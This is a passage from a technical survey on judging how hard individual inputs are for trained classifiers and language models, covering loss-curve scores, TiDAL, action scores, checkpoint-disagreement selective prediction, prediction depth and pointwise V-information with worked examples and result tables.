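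The rebuilt curve also differs from a training example's curve because training on an example lowers its loss directly, even if its label is wrong. Arriaga and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels and trained a small network for 85 epochs. By the end, the network reproduced 98.1% of the random labels and 99.0% of the correct ones, but it classified only 56.8% of the held-out images correctly. A training example's loss curve therefore reflects both how well its label fits what the network learns from other examples and how quickly the network memorises it, while a new instance's curve reflects only the first. A cut-off taken from the training examples will not transfer, so an engineer should set the cut-off for new instances on a held-out labelled sample run through the same checkpoints.

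The area under the margin changes most when it is computed for a new instance without a gold label. A mislabelled training example gets a negative value because training on its own label raises that label's score, while training on the other examples lowers it. The network doesn't train on a new instance, so this conflict doesn't arise. If the predicted label replaces the gold label, the last margin cannot be negative, and the average is negative only if the network's prediction changed late in training.

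Forgetting counts are harder to rebuild from saved checkpoints. Toneva and colleagues recorded the network's answer each time an example came up in training, so even their counts miss changes between presentations. A rebuilt count also misses any example that the network forgets and relearns between two checkpoints. Counting every change in the predicted label doesn't require the correct label, but it treats a switch from right to wrong the same as a switch from wrong to right.

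### Predicting the record with TiDAL

*TiDAL* (Kye, Choi and Chang, 2022) trains a model to predict the training record, so it doesn't need checkpoints. It chooses images for active learning, where running every checkpoint on a large unlabelled pool would take too much computation. TiDAL works in four steps.

1. As the classifier trains on labelled images, it averages each image's predicted probabilities over the epochs so far. The result, p̄(x), has one entry for each class, so it does not depend on which class is correct.
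2. A small added module reads the classifier's internal features and outputs its own estimate of p̄(x). It trains alongside the classifier to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
3. For an unlabelled image, the module estimates p̄(x) in a single pass.
4. The entropy of that estimate, or the gap between the predicted class and its best rival, serves as the uncertainty score.

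In the worked example, p̄ is (0.7, 0.3), which has an entropy of 0.61 nats, while the final probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.33. An instance that stayed at 0.9 throughout training has an entropy of 0.33 for both the average and the final probabilities. TiDAL can therefore distinguish instances learned slowly from those learned quickly, even when their final probabilities are the same, if its module predicts the average well.

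When Kye and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the module's estimate for images outside the training set was closer to the true average than the classifier's current probabilities were. This baseline is easy to beat, because those probabilities become sharper as training goes on and nothing makes them match an average over earlier epochs. A fairer comparison would use the final probabilities after a simple correction that makes them less extreme.

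The main evaluation measured the classifier's accuracy as annotators labelled the images each method selected. Across five image datasets, TiDAL mostly matched or beat six other selection methods, including random choice and ordinary entropy. It led throughout on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a method that predicts the final loss did better than one version of TiDAL at around 6,000 labels, but TiDAL finished ahead.

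These results show that TiDAL selects images that are useful to train on, but not that the classifier gets those images wrong. An image from a rare class can improve the next classifier even if the current one already classifies it correctly, and another example of a common mistake may add little. Kye and colleagues did not report an AUROC for detecting errors or a risk-coverage curve. In an earlier experiment, they used class size as a stand-in for difficulty. The averaged probabilities separated common classes from rare ones better than the final probabilities did, but this does not show that they can predict individual errors.

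TiDAL makes up for the missing training record, but it still lacks the correct label. Kye and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image throughout training, the image gets a low uncertainty score and never reaches an annotator.

### Action scores on language tasks

In *Difficulty Estimation in Natural Language Tasks with Action Scores*, Angelov, Tashu and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) extended the method from images to text. They trained one copy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to recognise six emotions in short sentences, and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained a third model, T5, to summarise chat conversations. After each of six training epochs, they recorded each model's loss on every validation item. For summaries, they averaged the loss over the words and word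 pieces so that length alone would not make an item look hard. They then compared the areas under the resulting loss curves with the entropy of each final model's predictions.

In the emotion task, where the model was 93% accurate, about a dozen sentences had large areas and almost no entropy. The inference task, where accuracy was 79%, had many more such examples. The largest area in the emotion task was 33.1 nats, for a sentence about a man "being overshadowed by the supporting characters". The dataset labels it "love", but the model answered "sadness" with an entropy of 0.01. An area of 33.1 nats over six epochs means the model typically gave "love" a probability of about 0.4%.

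Angelov and colleagues conclude that the action score finds difficult items that entropy misses. But the comparison is uneven because only the action score uses the gold label. Any score that includes the loss will flag an item when the model confidently predicts a different label. In this case the label is doubtful, since "sadness" seems the better answer.

Three other sentences from the same task show what remains without labels. The areas are sums of the losses published for each epoch.

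| Sentence | Gold label | Model's answers over six epochs | Loss area (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i cant seem to get passed feeling stunned" | surprise | surprise every time | 0.10 |
| "i started out feeling amazing" | joy | joy in the third epoch, otherwise surprise | 5.71 |
| "someone acting stupid in public" | anger | sadness every time | 28.02 |

An engineer could see without the correct label that the model's answers to the second sentence change during training. The answers to the first and third are equally steady, although one of these sentences has the smallest area under the loss curve of the three and the other has by far the largest. An engineer who kept only the predicted labels would therefore rank the second sentence as the hardest.

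The action score added least to entropy in summarisation, where the relationship between the two was nearly linear. Angelov and colleagues count this against the score, but it is encouraging for someone without labels, because entropy requires no reference summary and would recover most of the score's ranking. However, the loss on a summary measures how closely it matches one person's wording, not whether it is correct. For one conversation, T5 wrote that "Sophie's favorite will be home in 20 minutes", when Sophie was the one who would be home and the favourite was her dinner. That item had both a large area and high entropy, but a fluent, accurate summary in unexpected words could also have a large area.

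The study relied on scatter plots, clusters of loss curves and a reading of the most extreme items. It did not measure how well either score predicts errors, and it used only one model per task.

### Agreement across runs, architectures and scores

Two training runs of the same network differ in their random starting parameters and in the order of the examples, so the same instance gets a different loss curve in each run. The early papers still found fairly high agreement between runs. Forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 had an average correlation of 0.89 between single runs, and totals over two separate sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. On WinoGrande, the correlations between runs were 0.75 or higher for both confidence and variability. Action scores on CIFAR-10's test images correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 between runs of one architecture, but only at 0.61 to 0.71 between different architectures.

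Arriaga and colleagues also found that architectures agreed mostly on the easier images. When they kept only the images with the highest action scores, the correlations between architectures were low. Part of this drop is expected, since restricting any two measures to a narrow range lowers their correlation. But it means that one network's list of the hardest images is a poor guide to another's.

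Even when difficulty scores correlate highly between runs, a single instance's rank can be uncertain. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared a range of difficulty scores. The hardest examples generally varied most from run to run. Even after they averaged each score over five runs, the median example's rank differed in a second set of five by 3 to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. When they split the dataset into an easy half and a hard half, 5 to 20% of examples switched halves. A cut-off on the area under the loss curve from one run will therefore classify many borderline instances partly by chance.

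The different scores mostly measure the same thing. Kwok and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.6 between every pair of averaged scores, and a single component accounted for about 85% of their variation. Combining the scores did not make rankings more stable across runs. An engineer who already has the loss area therefore gains little from adding forgetting counts or margins. These results are all for training examples scored with their labels. Kwok and colleagues suggest that a second kind of difficulty may appear for examples outside the training set, which are the ones that matter after deployment.

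Architecture also systematically affects the scores. Scores on only eight well-chosen images were enough to tell whether a network belonged to the VGG or the ResNet family, two common designs for image recognition. Some instances are hard for one design and easier for the other, so difficulty scores from a small model's checkpoints can be misleading for a larger model.

Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on data they had deliberately made harder with wrong labels, unusual inputs or rare views. Confidence, variability and the area under the margin were the best general choices for finding the altered examples, and methods of the same type did not differ significantly. Scores based on probabilities, margins or losses ranked examples most consistently across runs. Forgetting counts were less consistent, despite the high correlations in Toneva and colleagues' study. A likely reason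 is that many examples are never forgotten, so their order is arbitrary.

Stability across runs matters most when describing the data. The part of a score that is specific to one training run may still help predict the mistakes of the network deployed from that run. Kwok and colleagues found some support for this in closely related scores, such as loss and accuracy during training, which predicted each other better within a single run than averages over many runs did.

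Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) extend the comparison to language models in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*. They adapted confidence and variability to tasks with several outputs, such as labelling each word's part of speech, by averaging the probabilities of the correct outputs. On sentiment data, most instances' scores changed only slightly when the network that produced them was replaced with one of three others, including an adapted model with 8 billion parameters. But the changes followed a different pattern for text written by language models. They infer that some of these synthetic examples are easier or harder for particular architectures, so scores that are stable across networks for human writing may not be stable for synthetic text.

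In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, presented in April 2026, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage asked whether signals that are easier to obtain could replace the training record. They trained three language models ten times each on a set of sentence pairs with several human labels per pair, and averaged the training scores over all runs. Disagreement among the annotators had a correlation of −0.30 with mean confidence and 0.24 with mean loss. The training scores therefore capture only a modest part of the ambiguity that people see. Variability, the score that depends least on the label, had a correlation of only 0.06 with disagreement.

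Features of the text did much worse. Toborek and colleagues tried sentence length, rare words, grammatical complexity, readability and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text before it trains on the task. None had an absolute correlation above 0.05 with any training score, and together they explained less than 10% of the variation. At least for this task, an engineer without checkpoints cannot substitute these features for the loss curve.

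## Agreement of earlier checkpoints and layers with the final answer

Two methods compute a score without labels, based on how early a model settled on its final answer. One compares that answer with the answers of earlier checkpoints, and the other compares it with the classes predicted from earlier layers of the finished network. Both assume that answers the model settled on late are more often wrong.

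### Scoring disagreement between checkpoints

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, run a new input through T saved checkpoints f_1, …, f_T, where f_T is the final model. At each checkpoint, they record whether the predicted class differs from the final one:

a_t(x) = 0 if f_t(x) = f_T(x), and 1 otherwise

They then add up the disagreements, giving later ones more weight:

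g(x) = Σ_t v_t a_t(x), with v_t = (t/T)^k

The system answers if g(x) is at or below a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. The setting k determines how much more late disagreements count than early ones, and with k = 0 all disagreements count equally. The formula does not use the new input's correct label.

With five checkpoints and k = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The last weight never contributes, because the final model always agrees with itself. The table shows four invented images that the final model classifies as dogs.

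| Image | Answers at checkpoints 1 to 5 | Checkpoints that disagree | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat, dog, dog, dog, dog | 1 | 0.04 |
| B | cat, cat, dog, dog, dog | 1 and 2 | 0.20 |
| C | dog, cat, dog, cat, dog | 2 and 4 | 0.80 |
| D | dog, dog, cat, cat, dog | 3 and 4 | 1.00 |

A plain count would give B, C and D the same score of 2. With the weights, a threshold of 0.5 accepts A and B and rejects C and D.

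Rabanser and colleagues also tried several other summaries of the same record. The time of the last disagreement varies a lot between training runs, and using it alone did worse than the weighted sum on every dataset. Counting how often the answer changed from one checkpoint to the next also did worse, as did the variability score from *Dataset Cartography*, which they adapted by replacing the correct class's raw score with the highest raw score.

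### Why late disagreements count for more

The method grew out of a guess about training. In an earlier version, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network is usually right about inputs that behave as if it had trained on them. Suppose a share e_t of the training examples disagrees with the final prediction at checkpoint t. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, then gives an upper bound on the share of training examples that behave as unusually as the new input:

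share ≤ e_t(1 − e_t) / |a_t(x) − e_t|²

If the new input disagrees at that checkpoint, a_t(x) is 1 and the bound becomes e_t / (1 − e_t). When 20% of training examples disagree early in training, the bound is 25%, so an early disagreement is not unusual. When only 1% disagree late in training, the bound is about 1%. The inequality is hardly needed here, since the share of training examples that disagree is simply e_t, but it shows why a late disagreement is more informative than an early one. The weights (t/T)^k only mimic this pattern, and the argument does not prove that unusual inputs get wrong answers.

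The evidence for that last step is experimental. Rabanser and colleagues tracked the average disagreement at each checkpoint. It soon fell towards zero for images the final model got right, in both the training and test sets, but stayed high through much of training for images the final model got wrong.

They also built a small example with two clusters of 1,000 points each and trained a linear classifier to separate them. When the clusters were far apart, the softmax probabilities and the checkpoint score both worked well. When the clusters overlapped, the final classifier was highly confident over large regions where the labels were mixed. But its boundary had kept moving during training, so the checkpoint score was high there.

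*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) offers another explanation. Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, and this randomness keeps the parameters moving among solutions that fit the data about equally well. If late checkpoints disagree about an input, several plausible models disagree about it. This also suggests when the method will fail. In a very large network, or with an aggressive learning-rate schedule, the late checkpoints can be almost identical and rarely disagree. If the training data change partway through, early disagreements may only reflect the older data.

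### Results on images

Rabanser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 (photographs of dishes) and Stanford Cars (photographs of car models). They saved a checkpoint every 50 batches, which gave between 800 and 2,200 per dataset, and compared the checkpoint score with three other methods. The simplest was the highest softmax probability. Self-adaptive training changes the loss function to use a running average of the network's own predictions. The deep ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

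The table gives the accuracy on the 80% of test images that each method ranked most reliable, averaged over five runs. The last column uses the checkpoint score averaged over all ten ensemble members.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all images | Softmax | Self-adaptive training | Checkpoint score | Deep ensemble | Ensemble with checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
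| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Food101 | 81.1% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.6% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.7% |

The checkpoint score beat the softmax probability on all four datasets, so the training history contains information about errors that the final probability lacks. The gains are modest. On CIFAR-100, the checkpoint score closes about a fifth of the gap between softmax and a perfect ranking, which would reach 93.9% at this coverage.

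The gain on CIFAR-10 matters most at strict thresholds. The model misclassified 1.3% of the images in the tenth with the highest softmax probabilities, but 0.0% of those in the tenth with the lowest checkpoint scores. On Stanford Cars, the corresponding error rates were 1.8% and 1.5%, so selecting images by checkpoint score avoided few of these errors.

Deep ensembles are somewhat better than the table suggests. To compare rankings fairly, Rabanser and colleagues stopped training early where necessary, so that every method had the same accuracy on the full test set. This removes one of the main advantages of an ensemble, because averaging several networks usually makes the answers more accurate too. In a further comparison on four datasets, ensembles had the largest area under the accuracy-coverage curve on all four, a measure that depends on both accuracy and ranking. AUROC, which measures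 ranking alone, was similar for the two methods: 0.938, 0.872, 0.986 and 0.932 for the checkpoint score, and 0.939, 0.880, 0.986 and 0.912 for the ensembles.

The main results use thresholds chosen on the test images, which is impossible after deployment. To check whether this mattered, the team set the thresholds on half of the test images and measured accuracy on the other half. The results were statistically indistinguishable. This is expected when both halves come from the same population, and it does not show that the thresholds would still work in a hospital whose patients change.

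### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Storing checkpoints is the only thing the checkpoint score adds to training. Like a rebuilt loss curve, it requires running each saved checkpoint on the new input.

Rabanser and colleagues found that 25 to 50 checkpoints gave good results at all levels of coverage, and that ten were enough if the system rejects no more than 30 to 50% of inputs. Ten checkpoints need as much storage and about as much computation per answer as an ensemble of ten, but they come from one training run instead of ten. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so ten copies at standard precision need roughly half a gigabyte. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes per copy at half that precision.

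Checkpoints can have a further advantage over ensembles on medical data. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much a model can reveal about any one patient, and each additional training run on the same patients weakens this protection or requires more noise. Rabanser therefore finds checkpoints better suited to private training than ensembles.

The weight setting k worked best at values from 1 to 3 across the four image datasets, although the team used 5 for Stanford Cars. Much larger values lowered accuracy at medium coverage because they discard most of the training history.

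### Numerical predictions and forecasts

Two predicted house prices are almost never identical, so for regression Rabanser and colleagues replace the yes-or-no disagreement with a distance:

a_t(x) = ‖f_t(x) − f_T(x)‖

If the final model values a house at $300,000 and the fourth of five checkpoints gave $310,000, that checkpoint adds 0.64 × 10,000 = 6,400 to the score when k = 2. For a forecast of several future values, they compute the distance at each future step r and add up all the steps:

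g(x) = Σ_r Σ_t v_t a_{t,r}(x)

Tests of the regression version used data on California house prices, concrete strength and the toxicity of chemicals to fish. The forecasting tests used data from the M4 competition and a set of hospital time series. In both settings, the checkpoint score performed about as well as a deep ensemble, and better when the system answered only a small share of cases. Networks trained to output their own estimate of uncertainty gave no useful signal.

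The networks in the regression experiments trained on the whole dataset at every step, so random batches didn't keep their parameters changing. Their checkpoints probably disagreed because some predictions converged more slowly than others. Rabanser's explanation of why the method works, which is based on random batches, is therefore incomplete.

These scores have the same units as the prediction, so a change of $10,000 counts equally for a cheap house and an expensive one. Engineers may need to rescale the distances when outputs vary widely in size.

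### Prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* looks for the same kind of agreement between the layers of a single trained network. The paper calls its score prediction depth and computes it in three steps.

1. They run the labelled training set through the network and store the activations after selected layers. They also include the raw input and the final softmax output.
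2. For a new input, they find the 30 nearest training examples at each of these points and take the most common label.
3. They compare these labels with the network's own answer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every label, through to the output, matches that answer.

Suppose the network's answer is "dog", and the nearest neighbours at layers 0 to 5 give cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog. The prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because layer 2 gives "cat". If the neighbours in the raw input already give "dog" and every later layer does too, the depth is 0.

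The method works for unseen inputs because it compares the layers with the network's own answer instead of the gold label. The researchers considered using the gold label, but they would have needed a separate rule for inputs the network gets wrong. They also considered using a linear classifier at each layer instead of nearest neighbours, but on CIFAR-10 a linear classifier could separate the training images perfectly after the first convolution, so it would have made every training image look easy.

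Prediction depth needs no earlier checkpoints and only one pass through the network, but it requires storing the whole training set's activations at every selected layer and searching them for each new input.

To test the score, the researchers trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image datasets, holding out a random tenth of the images each time. Networks were more often right about held-out images with a low prediction depth. The predicted class of these images also tended to stop changing early in training, so the two methods give somewhat overlapping information.

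Prediction depth also correlates with a score that is much easier to compute, the gap between the two highest raw class scores. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between average depth and the logarithm of this gap was −0.70 for one architecture. The study did not test whether depth predicts errors better than the gap does, so the case for depth's additional storage and searching is weaker than the case for checkpoints, which Rabanser and colleagues compared with softmax.

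Depth most closely tracks whether other networks would give the same answer. For each held-out image, the researchers found the most common answer among many trained networks and the share of networks that gave it. This share was always high for images with a low average depth, and its minimum fell linearly as depth increased. The depth in one network also predicted how far 24 other networks agreed. But this relationship holds whether the common answer is right or wrong.

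### The same image in training and after deployment

An image's prediction depth can differ greatly depending on whether the network trained on it. A network usually learns to reproduce its training labels, so a training image's depth shows how early the layers group it with other images that have its given label. A held-out image's depth shows how early the layers group it with the class the network predicts. The researchers used both depths to describe four kinds of image, with examples from CIFAR-10's "bird" class.

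| Kind of image | Depth when held out | Depth when in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | low | low | small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | low | high | birds flying against a blue sky |
| Ambiguous without its label | high | low | ostriches |
| Ambiguous even with its label | high | high | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Only the held-out depth is available for a new input. Without the training depth, an engineer can't tell a garden bird from a bird that looks like an airplane, or an ostrich from an unclear photograph. The network nearly always misclassifies the birds that look like airplanes.

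In one experiment, replacing the network's answer with that of the nearest neighbours at layer 4 raised accuracy from 25% to 98% on the 100 images that were most ambiguous without their labels. The middle of the network had grouped nearly all of these images with the correct class, and the later layers moved most of them to a wrong one.

This result can't be used directly after deployment, because choosing the images required their training depths and therefore their labels. The way the images were chosen also partly explains the result. A low training depth means an image's neighbours in the early layers mostly have its correct label, so a neighbour-based answer from an early or middle layer was likely to be right. Using that earlier answer for every image with a high depth would also change many answers that the later layers had got right.

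### Prediction depth in language models

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) applied prediction depth to five language models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The models gave single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. Instead of nearest neighbours, the team used the Tuned Lens, a set of small trained maps that convert the activations after each layer into next-token probabilities. They kept only the probabilities of the answer letters and defined the depth as the layer after which the most probable letter no longer changed.

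If hard questions took more layers, wrong answers should have greater depths. Some datasets had several versions, so the study reports 85 correlations between depth and giving a wrong answer, ranging from −0.168 to 0.484. Kim and colleagues say 80% are below 0.3 and 97% are positive, but in their table 58 of the 85 (68%) are below 0.3 and 81 (95%) are positive. By either count, wrong answers tend to settle slightly later.

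A correlation of 0.3 is not much use for deciding which answers to trust. If half the answers are wrong, and the depths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, that correlation corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, and the highest correlation in the study, 0.484, to about 0.78.

The results also vary too much between models and tasks for a single rule to cover them. On the easier half of a set of science exam questions, the correlation was 0.449 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.069 for Vicuna. On yes-or-no questions without a supporting passage, both Mistral models had negative correlations, so their wrong answers settled slightly earlier than their right ones.

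On average, the probability of the final answer jumped at about the same layers whether that answer was right or wrong, but it stayed lower afterwards for wrong answers. Right and wrong answers therefore differed mostly in how high the probability rose, which an engineer can read from the final output without looking at earlier layers.

The answer format may account for some of this. Before a model can output "C", it has to match its answer to a letter, and it may do so at about the same layer for every question. Depth would then reflect when the model chose the letter, even if some of the answers had settled much earlier. The study also counts every wrong answer as a sign of uncertainty, although a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Such errors would lower the correlations even if depth measured uncertainty well.

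Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may use their layers more flexibly. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model was more accurate, after allowing for chance. The instruction-tuned Llama showed a similar trend that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The two largest models, Vicuna and Mistral-Nemo, showed no significant trend, which counts against the suggestion. All five models are small by the standards of late 2026 and answered without writing out their reasoning, so the results may not hold for current models.

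### How often late settling means error

The next table shows error rates for the images whose answers settled earliest and latest, calculated from the published accuracies of the checkpoint score at different levels of coverage. The most stable half of the images has the lowest checkpoint scores, and the least stable fifth has the highest.

| Dataset | Error rate, all images | Most stable half | Least stable fifth |
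|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9% | 5.4% | 63% |
| Food101 | 18.9% | 1.7% | 54% |
| Stanford Cars | 22.4% | 3.0% | 69% |

Unstable answers are far more likely to be wrong than stable ones on every dataset, but whether an unstable answer is probably wrong depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the least stable tenth of the answers were right about 60% of the time, so a system that rejects them and refers them to a person would refer many cases it had answered correctly.

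The opposite mistake, trusting a stable answer that is wrong, is rarer on these datasets but harder to fix. On CIFAR-100, about one in nine of the network's errors were among the most stable half of its answers.

Suppose we give a classifier two new photographs, one of a garden bird and one of a bird flying against a blue sky. All five of its checkpoints classify the first as a bird and the second as an airplane, and the nearest neighbours at every layer have the same labels.

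| Photograph | Answer at every checkpoint and layer | Correct? | Checkpoint score | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden bird | bird | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Bird in flight | airplane | no | 0 | 0 |

No threshold on either score can accept the first answer and reject the second. Changing the weight setting k doesn't help, because there are no disagreements to weight. Saving more checkpoints helps only if one of them disagrees with the final answer.

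Training more networks from scratch catches some of these errors, because separate runs differ more than the checkpoints of a single run. On Stanford Cars, the error rate was 1.5% in the tenth of images with the lowest checkpoint scores and 0.5% in the tenth that the deep ensemble ranked highest. But even an ensemble is likely to fail on images that look like a different class. In the prediction-depth study, the 250 networks nearly always gave the same answer for images with a low average depth, including images where that answer was wrong.

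## Pointwise V-information with and without the correct label

Pointwise V-information (PVI) compares two models that differ only in that one receives the input and the other receives nothing. An instance counts as easy if the input makes the correct label much more probable. The original form of PVI needs that label, as the loss curve does, but researchers have since turned it into a confidence score for trained image classifiers.

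The V stands for a family of models, such as all the networks that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) could produce from BERT. Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) because mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, ignores limits on computation. Encrypting a film review leaves its mutual information with the reviewer's opinion unchanged, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But BERT could extract almost nothing about the opinion from the encrypted text. V-information measures only the information the family can use, and it equals mutual information when the family contains every possible function.

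### Two models and a subtraction

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied this idea to single instances in three steps.

1. Fine-tune a model g′ on labelled training examples.
2. Fine-tune a second copy, g, on the same labels with an empty string in place of every input. All it can learn is how common each label is.
3. For a labelled instance outside the training set, subtract the log-probabilities that the two models give the gold label.

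PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

PVI is measured in bits. A PVI of 1 means the input doubled the gold label's probability. A negative PVI means the input lowered that probability, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the model then does better by ignoring the input. The average PVI over a held-out set estimates the V-information of the whole dataset.

The term −log₂ g′[x](y) is the cross-entropy loss in bits, so PVI is the loss without the input minus the loss with it. If the dataset has K equally common labels, the loss without the input is always log₂ K, so ranking instances from highest to lowest PVI is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest loss under the fine-tuned model.

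### One model family and one dataset

The same words can have a different PVI in different datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "That was great!", which could come from restaurant reviews or film reviews. Both g′ and g learn from the dataset, so changing it changes both terms. An engineer who computes PVI for a new input therefore measures its difficulty relative to the population the training data came from, which may not be the population the system now serves.

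The choice of family matters as much. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network's features can contain a lot of information about the label that is too nonlinear for a given classifier to use. Nearly every instance might then be hard for a linear classifier but most of them easy for a deeper network using the same features.

PVI values can differ little between similar models. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models of modest size on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models' PVI values correlated with each other at above 0.80. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. The researchers attribute this to CoLA containing less information that these models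 can use, which makes the estimates noisier. PVI values from four training runs of BERT on SNLI correlated with each other at above 0.85, and BERT's values after one epoch correlated at 0.76 with its values after ten.

The shared gold label probably accounts for some of this agreement. If an annotator has given a sentence pair the wrong label, every competent model will give that label a low probability, so the models' PVI values will all be low. Without labels, this source of agreement disappears.

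### Wrong labels and shortcuts

PVI is particularly good for finding wrong labels. For example, SNLI labels "The woman is not laughing" as following from "An Asian woman dressed in a colorful outfit laughing", and BERT's PVI for the pair is −7.9 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues found several such errors among the ten SNLI pairs with the lowest PVI, and more among the ten lowest-PVI sentences in CoLA, including "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA labels ungrammatical.

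If BERT's own answer replaces the gold label, the example of the laughing woman no longer stands out. SNLI's three classes are about equally common, so a PVI of −7.9 means that BERT gave the dataset's label a probability of roughly 0.14%. The more probable of the other two classes has at least half of the rest, so the PVI of BERT's answer is between 0.58 and 1.58 bits, where 1.58 is the highest value possible with three balanced classes. This is arguably the better measure of how hard the sentences are, since the pair is not hard and only its label is wrong, but it can't be used to find the annotator's mistake.

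*The Gray Area* (2026) uses PVI to compare the difficulty of comments that Reddit moderators disagreed about with that of undisputed ones. The disputed comments have no clear gold label, so a low PVI may come from unclear text, or from clear text that the model classifies differently from whoever set the label.

A high PVI does not show that the model used the input sensibly. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. On SNLI, BERT could extract more than half a bit from the second sentence alone, though the task is to compare it with the first. Instances that are easy because of such shortcuts may become hard when the shortcuts fail, and the model's probabilities will not necessarily fall.

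### Where the half-bit threshold comes from

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that answers tended to be wrong when PVI was below about 0.5 bits on SNLI, on CoLA, and on MultiNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs. They present this as an advantage of measuring difficulty in bits, since accuracy can't be compared as directly across datasets with different labels.

Most of the pattern follows from arithmetic. A model must be right if it gives the gold label a probability above 1/2, because no other class can then have more. It must be wrong if it gives the gold label less than 1/K, because some other class then has more than 1/K. With K balanced classes, these limits correspond to PVI values of log₂ K − 1 and 0. For three classes, the model is right on every instance above 0.58 bits and wrong on every instance below 0, so the crossover must lie between those values.

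CoLA has two classes, and about 70% of its sentences are labeled grammatical. The model's answer changes at a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a pointwise V-information of −0.49 bits for a grammatical sentence and 0.74 bits for an ungrammatical one. A pooled threshold near 0.5 bits also falls between these two values.

The same arithmetic explains the large gap in average PVI between right and wrong answers, which for BERT was 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. The gap confirms that PVI behaves as its formula implies, but it is not evidence that PVI can predict errors, because the formula uses the correct label, which already determines whether the answer is wrong.

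The threshold cannot be applied unchanged to unlabelled inputs. In a balanced three-class task, if PVI is computed with the predicted label instead of the gold one, a value below 0.5 bits means only that the model's top probability is below 0.47. An engineer who used that cut-off would accept nearly every confident answer, including the wrong ones.

### Two substitutes for the gold label

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and the fine-tuned model gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Without the input, each class has a probability of 0.5. PVI is then log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits if the answer is right and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits if it is wrong.

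Without the correct label, one substitute is to compute the PVI of the predicted label, as with the loss curves. The other is to average the PVI of every possible label, weighted by the model's probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−2.32) = 0.53.

| Score (bits) | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PVI of the gold label | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| PVI of the predicted label | 0.85 | 0.85 |
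| Average over the model's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The average has a familiar form. Writing it out gives

Σ_c g′[x](c) log₂ ( g′[x](c) / g[∅](c) ) = KL(g′[x] ‖ g[∅])

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, so it measures how far the input moved the model from its starting guess. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this is the label-free estimate of PVI with the lowest mean squared error. Even then, the PVI of single instances varies around 0.53 bits with a standard deviation of 0.95 bits.

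If the probabilities are not accurate, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Let q be the true distribution of labels among inputs like this one. The true average is

E[PVI | x] = KL(q ‖ g[∅]) − KL(q ‖ g′[x])

When q equals the model's output, the second term is zero and the formula gives 0.53 again. But if only 60% of such answers are right, the two terms are 0.03 and 0.45, and the true average is −0.42 bits. The model would get a lower loss on such inputs by ignoring them. Neither substitute can detect this because neither can be negative. A divergence is never negative, and with balanced classes the predicted label's probability is never below 1/K. Estimating the second term requires labelled data from similar inputs.

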